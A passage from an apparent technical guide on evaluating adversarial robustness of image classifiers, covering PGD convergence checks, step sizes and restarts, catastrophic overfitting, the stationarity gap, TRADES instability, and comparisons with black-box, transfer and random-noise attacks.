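Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used the released code and models and raised the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100. They report that this alone lowered accuracy significantly, but give no figure. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps or until it converged. With randomly chosen target classes, the model gave the attacker's class for 98.6 percent of images and the correct class for 0.6 percent. An untargeted attack, for which any wrong class counts, reduced accuracy to 0.1 percent. Plots of the loss at each step showed that the attack generally needed more steps on the defended network than on an ordinary one. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, both networks still ended up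 near zero accuracy, so the defense had slowed PGD down without making the network more robust.

The drop from 27.9 to 0.6 percent does not cleanly measure the effect of extra steps, however. The defense's creators acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The change from 20 to 100 steps is better evidence because the code and model stayed the same.

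### How many iterations are enough

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge in "under 100 or 1000 iterations" with a step size of 1 (1/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1). Black-box attacks often take orders of magnitude more, and they did not consider 100,000 queries abnormal. They also cited a white-box attack that needed a million iterations. They saw little reason to limit iterations, since few realistic attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

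AutoAttack, the standard tool since then, uses shorter runs and a better algorithm. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) call it the mainstream benchmark. It spreads up to about 1,000 APGD iterations per image over ten runs, and its black-box component stops at 5,000 queries, far below the 2019 figure. Plain PGD runs are often much shorter. Li and colleagues used ten steps to choose between saved versions of a network during training, and used AutoAttack for the final test. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps and three random starts for the final robust accuracy, and left AutoAttack to future work. Twenty steps may well be enough for the small networks in that study, but the logit-pairing evaluation also used 20, so a 20-step attack needs a convergence check each time.

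Durgule's study, from August 2026, examined how much the curves reveal about robustness. Durgule trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale pictures of clothing, in three ways: on clean images only, and with adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training | Clean | PGD at 0.1 | PGD at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
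| Clean images only | 91.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0 | 73.0 | 8.4 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4 | 75.3 | 68.2 |

For each model, Durgule also recorded every step of a 20-step attack from a single random start on 3,000 images that the model classified correctly. The mean loss leveled off before the last step, which Durgule takes as a sign that 20 steps were enough. That is reasonable for the average, but the mean can level off while the loss is still rising on a minority of images.

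The two adversarially trained networks had nearly the same mean loss at the last step, 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this with the 60-point gap in their robust accuracy and concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish robust models from weak ones. The comparison doesn't work because the loss curves are for a budget of 0.1 and the 60-point gap is for 0.2. At 0.1 the two networks are about equally robust, so we would expect similar loss curves.

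Another of Durgule's measurements better supports the general caution. The cosine similarity between successive gradients is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, although their robust accuracies at the smaller budget differed by two points. The smoothness of the attack's path is therefore a poor measure of the model's robustness.

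Durgule found that the number of steps until the first wrong label separated the models most clearly. This measure is nearly the same as robust accuracy, since an evaluator would count the images that never fail as robust. But a histogram of these step counts is still a useful convergence check. If many images fail in the last few steps, the evaluator stopped the attack too early.

### Step size and random restarts

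From a random starting point, a pixel value may have to cross the whole permitted range, a distance of $2\epsilon$, so the number of steps times the step size should be at least $2\epsilon$. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 12 steps of $\epsilon/6$, which can reach the surface of the allowed region from anywhere inside it. A step size of $\epsilon/4$ is common. Durgule used it, as did *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which ran 50 iterations from each of 10 random starts. Crossing the range takes eight steps of this size, so a ten-step attack has only two left for changes of direction.

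Steps that are too large cause a different problem, which the doubling test can miss. Suppose the loss peaks when one pixel changes by 0.015, the model errs only for changes between 0.013 and 0.017, and the attack starts at zero with steps of 0.010. The first step brings the change to 0.010, where the gradient still points up, so the second brings it to 0.020. There the gradient points back down, and the third step returns it to 0.010. The attack keeps alternating between these two values, so running 2,000 iterations instead of 20 doesn't help. With steps of 0.005, the attack reaches 0.015 on the third step and finds the adversarial example.

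The evaluator should try several step sizes, for example $\epsilon$, $\epsilon/4$ and $\epsilon/10$, each with enough iterations to cross the allowed perturbation range, and count an image as broken if any run breaks it. APGD adjusts its step size automatically, which reduces the need for this manual search.

Restarts help against searches that get stuck. If a run from a random point breaks a given image with probability $p$, then $R$ independent runs break it with probability

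$$1 - (1-p)^R.$$

When $p = 0.1$, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 10 percent with one run, 65 percent with ten and 99.5 percent with fifty. Restarts don't help if $p = 0$. The formula applies when the evaluator combines the runs image by image.

Carlini and colleagues recommend trying random starts at least once to check that they don't change the result much, and report that at least ten have worked well in earlier studies. Extra starts have little effect on ordinary adversarially trained networks. Wong and colleagues attacked eight ImageNet models with one start and with ten. Accuracy fell from 43.46 to 43.43 percent for one model, and the largest drop was 1.1 points. This fits the tightly clustered loss values that Mądry and colleagues found with their 100,000 restarts. An evaluator who sees accuracy fall by ten points after adding restarts should suspect that the search often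 gets stuck, and keep adding restarts until accuracy stops falling.

### Why one-step attacks should not win

Let $g$ be the gradient at the original image, the only one that FGSM uses, and $\delta$ the perturbation. If the gradient were the same everywhere in the allowed region, the loss would change by exactly $\delta \cdot g = \sum_i \delta_i g_i$. Each term is at most $\epsilon |g_i|$, and it reaches this value when $\delta_i = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. So

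$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \delta \cdot g = \epsilon \|g\|_1,$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $g$. The FGSM perturbation attains this maximum.

In the linear case, PGD with enough steps reaches the same corner as FGSM, so both attacks break the same images. When the gradient changes across the region, PGD can change direction because it recomputes the gradient after each step, which FGSM can't do with its single step. PGD should therefore break at least as many images as FGSM. If it breaks fewer, Carlini and colleagues suspect a mistake in the iterative attack and suggest looking at the iteration curves described above.

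A modest advantage for PGD over FGSM is normal. A very large one means that the loss surface is strongly curved, which can happen when a network has been trained on FGSM examples. People use FGSM training because it needs only one extra gradient per image, whereas PGD training needs one for every step. Wong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at a budget of 8/255. It classified 85.18 percent of clean images correctly, but 0.00 percent under PGD. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting because a reasonably robust network loses all its robustness within one or two passes through the training data.

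Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed the collapse in a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with the same dataset and budget. Around epoch 23, accuracy fell from 40.1 to 0.0 percent under PGD but rose from 43.5 to 86.7 percent under FGSM. Someone who tested only with FGSM would have concluded that robustness had doubled. Before the collapse, the two attacks were nearly interchangeable, and the average PGD loss was never more than 1.05 times the average FGSM loss. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the same pattern around epoch 13 in a related network, and reports that it also occurs when a network trains on one-step examples from DeepFool, another gradient attack.

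There are competing explanations. Wong and colleagues suspected that the training examples vary too little. FGSM changes every pixel value by $-\epsilon$, 0 or $\epsilon$, so a network may learn to resist only those values. They supported this by finding that PGD perturbations against an overfitted network tend to lie further inside the allowed range than those against a network that has not overfitted. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes how this distorts the decision boundary, so that the model appears robust at the full perturbation but fails at a smaller one. This would also explain how the FGSM-trained network in the previous section could do better at 16/255 than at 8/255.

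Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the variety hypothesis by training networks on PGD examples with every perturbation moved to a corner of the allowed box, so that the networks saw no values in between. Accuracy under PGD was 50.64 percent, against 50.48 percent with ordinary PGD training, so using only corners is evidently harmless if the attack picks them well. They argue instead that the loss becomes strongly nonlinear close to the image, so a single gradient no longer leads to a good corner. They show that even one convolutional filter can cause this. I find their experiment hard to reconcile with variety as the main cause, though the observation about in-between values still holds for networks that have already collapsed.

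The collapse is easy to detect. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran PGD with five steps and one start on a single batch of training images, and they stopped training when accuracy under this attack suddenly dropped. The resulting network had 38.86 percent accuracy under the full PGD attack. Starting FGSM from a random point during training, with a step of 10/255, avoided the collapse and gave 46.06 percent. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this remedy works only in a narrow range. When they trained and tested with perturbations of up to 10/255, accuracy fell back to 0 percent.

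### The stationarity gap

Iteration curves show whether an attack is still making progress, but a flat curve doesn't show whether it has converged. Wang and colleagues proposed measuring convergence for each image with the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC), which is the largest further gain in loss within the budget, as estimated from the current gradient.

Let $\delta = x_t - x$ be the current perturbation and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $x_t$. Moving to another allowed perturbation $\delta'$ changes the loss by about $(\delta' - \delta) \cdot g$. The gap is the maximum of this quantity:

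$$c(x_t) = \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} (\delta' - \delta) \cdot g = \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \delta' \cdot g \;-\; \delta \cdot g.$$

The second term comes out of the maximum because $\delta$ is fixed. The first is the maximum that FGSM attains, $\epsilon \|g\|_1$. Hence

$$c(x_t) = \epsilon \|g\|_1 - \delta \cdot g = \sum_i \big(\epsilon |g_i| - \delta_i g_i\big).$$

Every term of the sum is nonnegative because $|\delta_i| \leq \epsilon$, so the gap is at least zero. It equals zero exactly at a stationary point.

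Take two pixel values, a budget of 0.1 and a gradient of $(3, -1)$. Then $\epsilon \|g\|_1 = 0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$. For the perturbation $(0.1, 0.05)$,

$$c = 0.4 - (0.1 \times 3 - 0.05 \times 1) = 0.4 - 0.25 = 0.15.$$

The first value is already at its upper limit and contributes nothing. The second should go down but sits at 0.05. Moving it to −0.1 covers a distance of 0.15 at a slope of 1, which is the promised gain. For the perturbation $(0.1, -0.1)$,

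$$c = 0.4 - (0.3 + 0.1) = 0,$$

so the attack has reached a stationary point.

If the gradient is $(0, 0)$, both terms vanish and the gap is 0 for every perturbation, including the starting point. Wang and colleagues count a zero gradient inside the region as optimal convergence, but the point may instead be a minimum, a saddle point or part of a flat region. PGD on the network with rounded logits has a gap of zero throughout, even though it never moves. A gap of zero therefore proves only that the attack has reached a stationary point.

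Very small gradients cause a milder version of the same problem. With a gradient of $(0.003, -0.001)$, the perturbation $(0.1, 0.05)$ has a gap of 0.00015, which looks like near-perfect convergence even though the second value is as badly placed as before. Dividing the gap by $\epsilon \|g\|_1$ removes the effect of scale and gives 0.375 in both cases. The ratio is undefined when the gradient is zero, so the evaluator can at least notice that case.

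The formula can also raise a false alarm because it ignores the limits on valid pixel values. If a black pixel has a negative gradient, it adds $\epsilon |g_i|$ to the gap even though the attacker cannot make the pixel any darker. To avoid this, the evaluator can take the maximum over only the values allowed for each pixel.

The evidence that the gap tracks attack strength comes from networks with usable gradients. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD examples, attacked the test images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255, and sorted the results into 20 groups by gap, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with a smaller gap had lower accuracy and higher loss, and both relations were roughly linear. They also tracked 20 random images step by step, and the gap fell steadily toward zero on all of them, while the loss leveled off at widely different values. The gap is therefore more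 practical than the loss for checking convergence, because an evaluator knows that the gap should reach zero but doesn't know in advance how high the loss on an image can go. One of the six automatic indicators of attack failure instead uses the loss curve to detect incomplete optimization.

### Masking in TRADES training

Li and colleagues used the gap to monitor TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training from 2019. TRADES minimizes the cross-entropy on the clean image plus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for the difference between the model's predictions on the clean image and on a perturbed one. Because this penalty resembles logit pairing, Li and colleagues suspected that TRADES could also cause gradient masking.

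They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with a budget of 8/255 and $\beta = 3$. Two runs that differed only in their random seed gave these accuracies, in percent:

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | APGD-CE | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6 | 24.4 | 23.9 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable | 55.9 | 28.7 | 19.2 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

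The unstable network appears more robust than the regular one under the ten-step attack, but about half as robust under AutoAttack. Replacing the ten steps of PGD with 100 iterations of APGD-CE lowers accuracy by half a point on the regular network and by 9.5 points on the unstable one, so a longer attack would have exposed the problem. However, APGD-CE still overstates the unstable network's robustness by almost nine points. The largest further drop comes from Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

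Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight points. At the settings above, 7 of 10 seeds were unstable. All 10 were unstable with $\beta = 1$, and none were with $\beta = 6$. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more frequent. Instability was rare on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run out of six at $\beta = 1$ and none at $\beta = 3$ or $6$. The finding is therefore a reason for caution about particular settings and doesn't discredit every TRADES result.

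In the unstable run they examined most closely, the gap rose sharply at epoch 102 and stayed high, while accuracy under ten-step PGD hardly moved. In some epochs the network classified adversarial training images more accurately than clean ones, which violates the zero-budget rule. Researchers usually keep the version of the network with the highest accuracy under a short PGD attack, which favors epochs in which masking inflates that accuracy.

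Whenever the gap exceeded a threshold at the end of an epoch, Li and colleagues excluded that version of the network from selection and added Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. On the seeds that had been unstable, the average difference in accuracy between ten-step PGD and AutoAttack fell from 14.7 to 4.5 points, close to the 4.3 points of regular runs. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9 to 20.0 percent.

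The trigger worked because the masking in these runs made the loss surface jagged, which left PGD far from a stationary point. Li and colleagues generalize from this and treat a smaller gap as a sign of less masking. But the ballot classifiers with zero gradients would get a perfect score by that rule. Evaluators should therefore report $\|g\|_1$ with the gap, which takes no extra work because the formula already contains it.

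## Comparing gradient attacks with black-box attacks and random noise

Extra iterations, restarts and the stationarity gap all rely on the model's gradient, so they reveal little when that gradient is useless. An attack that doesn't use the gradient gives an independent check. The evaluator can query the model for its outputs, transfer adversarial examples from another model, or add random noise. If any of these succeeds on an image where PGD failed with the same perturbation budget, PGD missed an adversarial example.

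### What a black-box win proves

A perfect white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so it never does worse than a black-box attacker. PGD has no such guarantee, because it follows the gradient of one loss and cannot switch to another method when that gradient vanishes.

A black-box attack that beats PGD proves that PGD missed some adversarial examples, but not that the gradients are masked. *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the black-box attack that AutoAttack later adopted, gives a mild example. On an MNIST network trained with TRADES, the best white-box attack had left 93.33 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.3. Square Attack lowered this to 92.58 percent, using 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image. A difference of less than a percentage point after that much searching is weak evidence of masking, since it may only mean that the last few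 adversarial examples are hard to find.

### Attacks that query the model

Score-based attacks need the model's class probabilities or logits. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) uses them to estimate the gradient. It shifts all pixel values at once by a small amount $h$, each up or down at random, and compares the loss with the loss after the opposite shift. With $v$ for the vector of random signs, the estimate is

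$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(x + hv) - L(x - hv)}{2h}\, v.$$

This takes two queries regardless of image size, but the estimate is noisy, so the attacker averages over several random vectors. With $n$ vectors and $d$ pixel values, the cosine similarity between the averaged estimate and the true gradient is roughly $\sqrt{n/(n+d)}$.

Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it first adds vertical stripes to the image. It then repeatedly picks a random square, pushes each color channel inside it to the upper or lower limit, and keeps the change if the loss improves. Squares work well because convolutional filters are also small squares, and they respond most when all the pixels under them change together. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels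 instead.

Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model misclassifies and moves it toward the original in small random steps that keep it misclassified. Such attacks are slow, but Carlini and colleagues note that a defense has fewer ways to block them by accident. They recommend running at least one gradient-free attack and one that uses only labels.

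The choice of attack can decide the outcome. *Square Attack* reports these accuracies, in percent, for the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The network had trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, but the attacks here had an $\ell_2$ budget:

| $\ell_2$ budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | SignHunter | SimBA | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
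| 2.0 | 79.6 | 59.8 | 95.9 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 16.7 |
| 2.5 | 69.2 | 36.0 | 94.9 | 75.8 | 32.4 | 2.4 |
| 3.0 | 57.6 | 12.7 | 93.8 | 58.1 | 12.5 | 0.6 |

The last four columns show black-box attacks with 10,000 queries per image. At a budget of 2.0, three of them do worse than PGD with a single start. An evaluator who tried only those three would have seen PGD beat the black-box attacks, as expected, and passed the evaluation, although the true robust accuracy is at most 16.7 percent. SignHunter fails because it changes every pixel by the same amount. At this budget, that amount is $2/\sqrt{784} \approx 0.07$, and the network was trained to resist changes of 0.3.

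A good black-box attack can also save a great deal of computation. On MNIST at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, a model defended with clean logit pairing, a relative of adversarial logit pairing, had 62.4 percent accuracy after one PGD run and 4.1 percent after 10,000 restarts. A single run of Square Attack, which is black-box, lowered accuracy to 6.1 percent.

When a black-box attack does worse than a gradient attack, this is better evidence against gradient masking if the black-box attack is known to be strong. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared SPSA with PGD on models that classify an image by its weighted similarity to the training images. For one such model on Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, accuracy was 78.6 percent under SPSA and 66.3 percent under PGD. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, the figures at 32/255 were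 72.8 and 35.5 percent. Yadav and colleagues conclude that there is no gradient masking. But they averaged only 16 random vectors per step for most models, and the images have 784 pixels, so the formula above gives a cosine similarity of about 0.14. An attack this weak could beat PGD only if PGD failed badly, so the result rules out severe masking and not much else. Their one positive finding is more informative, because even this SPSA attack exposed masking on random-feature classifiers with a Laplace kernel, which approximate these models and take less computation.

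*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) makes the same argument with better evidence. Square Attack was the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks against the paper's defense, which the paper takes as a sign that the defense does not obfuscate gradients. This evidence is better because Square Attack has beaten PGD on several models with masked gradients, although AutoAttack allows it few queries.

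### Comparing image by image

Average accuracies can be in the right order even when PGD misses many adversarial examples. The invented figures below are for two models tested on the same 1,000 images.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks break the image | 395 | 200 |
| Only PGD breaks it | 105 | 300 |
| Only the black-box attack breaks it | 5 | 200 |
| Neither breaks it | 495 | 300 |
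| Accuracy under PGD | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy under the black-box attack | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy under both combined | 49.5% | 30.0% |

PGD appears ten points stronger on both models. On model A, it missed adversarial examples for five images, which is no great concern because Carlini and colleagues expect a few such cases. On model B, however, PGD failed on 500 images, and at least 200 of them do have adversarial examples.

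To write this as a formula, let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $x$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ images,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a c_a(x) \;\leq\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x c_a(x).$$

The left side is the accuracy when an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it, and the right side is the accuracy under the single attack that is strongest on average. Carlini and colleagues report that the two are often very close, so a 20-point gap like model B's is a warning sign.

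The evaluator should then look for common features among the images on which only the black-box attack succeeded. On the SimpleCNN ballot classifier, these would probably have been filled bubbles, because almost none of those gave PGD a gradient to follow. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses, automates a version of this comparison.

### Transfer from another model

A transfer attack searches for adversarial images on a substitute model, so gradient masking in the target cannot hinder the search. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute that is as similar to the target as possible and trained on the same data. If the defense adds layers to an ordinary network, the network without those layers is a good choice. They also suggest using adversarially trained substitutes and finding images that fool several substitutes at once. The attack should make the substitute misclassify the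 image with high confidence, because an image that barely crosses the substitute's decision boundary may not cross the target's.

The thermometer encoding defense shows how much transfer attacks can reveal. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, with a 1 for each tenth that the value exceeds. The row changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" therefore introduced a white-box attack for these discrete inputs and also used it for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the trained network kept 80 percent accuracy under this attack at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

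The paper that proposed the defense also reported a transfer attack from an ordinary adversarially trained network, which reduced accuracy to 67 percent. The white-box attack had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 13 percent of the test images. Athalye and colleagues pointed this out and attacked the defense with BPDA, replacing each jump in the encoding with a ramp that starts at the same threshold for the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 30 percent, compared with about 50 percent for adversarial training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute the difference to the weak attack used in training, which did not prepare the network for a better one.

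Transfer revealed the flaw here but underestimated its effect on measured accuracy. An evaluator who replaced 80 percent with 67 percent would still have overstated robust accuracy by at least 37 points.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can influence a model. One common training method caps the size of each example's gradient at a value $C$ and adds random noise whose strength depends on a parameter $\sigma$. Tursynbek and colleagues had reported that some settings of $C$ and $\sigma$ also make networks more robust, but they had tested this only with gradient attacks. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) repeated the test on MNIST with a wider range of attacks.

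On a custom network trained privately with $C = 10$ and $\sigma = 2$ or $3$, PGD's success rate at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 leveled off below 100 percent after about ten steps. With $\sigma = 2$, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 98.3 percent of images within an $\ell_2$ distance of 1, compared with 19.1 percent for the same network trained without privacy. This suggests that the PGD plateau did not reflect robustness. PGD did not plateau this way on a second architecture, LeNet, and every private version of LeNet was easier to attack than the non-private one.

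The subset argument does not strictly apply to this comparison, because the two attacks used different norms. An attacker can turn one black pixel white within an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 but not within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The Boundary Attack's examples may therefore lie outside the region that PGD searched.

Two other results from the study fill this gap. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that causes an error, succeeded on every image for the network with $\sigma = 2$, with a reported perturbation of 0.29. No single pixel can change by more than the $\ell_2$ length of the whole perturbation, so a perturbation this short also fits within PGD's $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. If 0.29 is the largest distance the attack needed, PGD could have broken all of those images. Boenisch and colleagues also transferred PGD examples between the networks at the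 same budget, and the networks on which direct PGD had leveled off were the most vulnerable to them.

The Carlini-Wagner attack also uses gradients, so the gradients were useful for at least one attack. It uses a form of the margin loss, which suggests that a saturated cross-entropy may have stopped PGD, as on the ballot classifiers. Boenisch and colleagues did not run PGD with a margin loss to test this.

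The transfer results also support the advice to use confident examples. PGD examples, which could use the full perturbation budget, transferred much better than those from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which stops soon after it crosses the decision boundary.

### A failed transfer as evidence against masking

In the thermometer and privacy cases, successful transfer revealed a weak attack. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) use failed transfer to argue that a model's gradients are sound. They studied EMS-YOLO, an object detector built as a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in binary pulses. Accuracy was measured by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. PGD with ten steps at 8/255 reduced mAP from 0.528 to 0.042, but the detector still reported 71 percent as many objects as before, nearly all of them wrong. APGD with 100 steps removed 89 percent of the detections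 but left a slightly higher mAP of 0.056.

Kang and Baek acknowledge that a stronger attack doing less damage looks like a sign of obfuscated gradients. Their main argument against this explanation is that perturbations transferred from other detectors had no effect. If the model's gradients were obfuscated, transfer attacks should break it more easily than white-box attacks.

Transfer alone cannot support this conclusion. A transferred example that works proves that the white-box attack missed something, but one that fails may only reflect an unsuitable substitute. Kang and Baek found that perturbations made on other detectors didn't work on EMS-YOLO, and that perturbations made on EMS-YOLO didn't work on the other detectors. These detectors may share few adversarial examples, in which case transfer would have failed with or without masking. A useful control would be to test whether the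 same transferred images succeed against an unmasked detector similar to EMS-YOLO.

The index used to measure the effect also doesn't show, on its own, that transfer did nothing. It subtracts the percentage drop in the number of detections from the percentage drop in mAP, so a value near zero means only that the two drops were similar. That can happen when a perturbation has no effect or when it suppresses nearly all detections. A conventional detector that lost 99.6 percent of its detections under PGD scored −3.7. Transfer into EMS-YOLO scored −13 or lower, so the number of detections must have fallen by at least 13 percentage points more than the mAP.

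Other evidence makes complete masking unlikely. The white-box attack reduced accuracy to nearly zero, and a variant aimed at the internal state of the spiking units reduced it slightly further on EMS-YOLO but had almost no effect on the other spiking detectors. The odd ordering of the two attacks also has a simpler explanation, which is that the loss they both minimized, the total confidence of the detections, is an imperfect stand-in for accuracy. APGD reduced this loss more because it removed far more detections, even though the small difference in mAP went the other way.

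Partial gradient masking is still possible. A binary pulse has no useful derivative, so EMS-YOLO trains with a smooth surrogate, much like the substitute in BPDA. An attack that uses this surrogate therefore follows approximate gradients. Kang and Baek leave query attacks and the full AutoAttack to future work. A query attack would be the more direct test because it needs no substitute model.

### The arithmetic of random noise

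The simplest black-box attack draws random perturbations within the budget and checks the predicted label for each. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the allowed region is adversarial. A single uniform sample misses it with probability $1 - p$, so $N$ independent samples all miss with probability

$$(1-p)^N.$$

For a 95 percent chance of at least one hit, the chance that all $N$ random samples miss must equal 0.05, so the adversarial fraction of the region must be $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx 3/N$. With 100,000 samples, this is about 0.00003. If the adversarial part fills only a millionth of the region, the chance of at least one hit is 9.5 percent.

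Regions far smaller than this can still be easy for a gradient attack to find. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Take a linear model in which each value has a weight of $+1$ or $-1$ on the margin. FGSM moves every value in the harmful direction and changes the margin by $3{,}072\,\epsilon$. With uniform random noise, the contributions mostly cancel, and the change has a standard deviation of only

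$$\epsilon\sqrt{3{,}072/3} = 32\,\epsilon.$$

If a margin change of $307\,\epsilon$ is enough to make the model err, FGSM needs only a tenth of its budget. Random noise would have to produce a margin change 9.6 standard deviations from the mean, which has a probability below $10^{-21}$. Moving every value by exactly $\pm\epsilon$, with random signs, raises the probability to only about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ per sample.

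If random sampling finds an adversarial example for an image that PGD failed to break, that is strong evidence that the PGD attack is failing, because the adversarial region is probably large and PGD still missed it. Finding none is very weak evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 samples per image, while Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand on about a hundred images. Carlini and colleagues also advise starting with large perturbations and, after each success, accepting only smaller ones. In tests with planted adversarial examples, random sampling also measures how hard the test is.

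### When the black-box attack fails too

The comparison gives no information if the defense also disrupts the black-box attack. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues named randomized models as the most common case. Suppose an attacker estimates a slope from two outputs a distance $h$ apart, and the model's randomness adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to each. The noise in the estimate is then

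$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,s}{h}.$$

With $s = 0.01$ and $h = 0.001$, this is about 14. If the true slope is 1, the attacker needs about 200 repetitions to bring the noise down to the size of the slope, and 20,000 to bring it down to a tenth of that. A larger $h$ reduces the noise but averages the slope over a wider interval. EOT avoids the division by $h$ because it averages gradients from backpropagation. Noise can also mislead Square Attack, which may keep a useless change because a lucky random draw made the loss look better.

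Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the randomness to a single value and checking that the attacks succeed on the resulting deterministic model. If the attacks fail, something other than the randomness is stopping them. If they succeed, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and measure how the success rate changes.

Randomized models can also cause false alarms. If a model misclassifies an unaltered image once in a thousand tries, 100,000 samples of random noise will produce about 100 apparent hits even if the noise has no effect. The evaluator should rerun every hit with fresh randomness. Athalye and colleagues applied a strict version of this check to two randomized defenses, counting an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

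Deterministic defenses can also interfere with this comparison. If a model returns only a label or thresholded class scores, score-based attacks get little information, though decision-based attacks still apply. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a deterministic defense that shapes the gradient information attackers can extract through queries. It reports lower success rates for four attacks on two datasets, with no loss of clean accuracy. On such a model, PGD may beat the query attacks only because the defense weakens them, so their failure would not be evidence that PGD is strong.

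A single mechanism might also weaken both kinds of attack. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports success rates of 31.2 to 37.2 percent for gradient attacks and 18.7 to 31.5 percent for attacks without gradients, and concludes that the robustness is genuine. But bit-depth reduction rounds the input features, which can make the output constant over small regions. PGD then has no useful gradient, and a score-based attack that takes small steps finds no change in the score. The black-box attacks also used few queries, averaging 2,847 for Square Attack and 1,923 for the decision-based HopSkipJump. Larger steps and a much higher query limit would help show whether the model is robust or the rounding stopped both kinds of attack.

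## Inspecting the gradients and the loss surface

The comparisons described so far can show that an attack is weak, but they rarely show why. To find the cause, an evaluator can measure the model's gradients and loss directly. Most of these measurements take only a few passes through the model, so the evaluator can make them before running any attack.

### What to measure first

For each test image, the evaluator computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and counts the images whose gradient is exactly zero or contains undefined values. PGD cannot move an image with a zero gradient. An undefined entry either corrupts the perturbation or is treated as zero without warning, depending on the software.

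The evaluator should also record the loss and the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest logit among the other classes. A loss near zero with a large gap means that the cross-entropy has saturated.

Computing the gradient twice for the same image exposes randomness. On a deterministic model, the two gradients have a cosine similarity of 1, apart from rounding errors. A clearly lower value means the model's computation involves randomness.

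The last measurement tests whether the loss changes as the gradient predicts. A small step $h$ in the direction $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ should raise the loss by about $h\|g\|_1$, so the ratio

$$r(h) = \frac{L(x + h\,\mathrm{sign}(g)) - L(x)}{h\,\|g\|_1}$$

should be close to 1. If $\|g\|_1 = 40$ and $h = 0.0005$, the predicted rise is 0.02, and a measured rise of 0.019 gives a healthy ratio of 0.95. If the ratio is far from 1 at every small $h$, the computed gradient is not the slope of the loss. The cause may be a bug, a layer without a derivative, or randomness. If the ratio is near 1 for tiny steps but close to zero or negative at the attack's own step size, the gradient is correct but the surface bends too sharply, and smaller steps may help.

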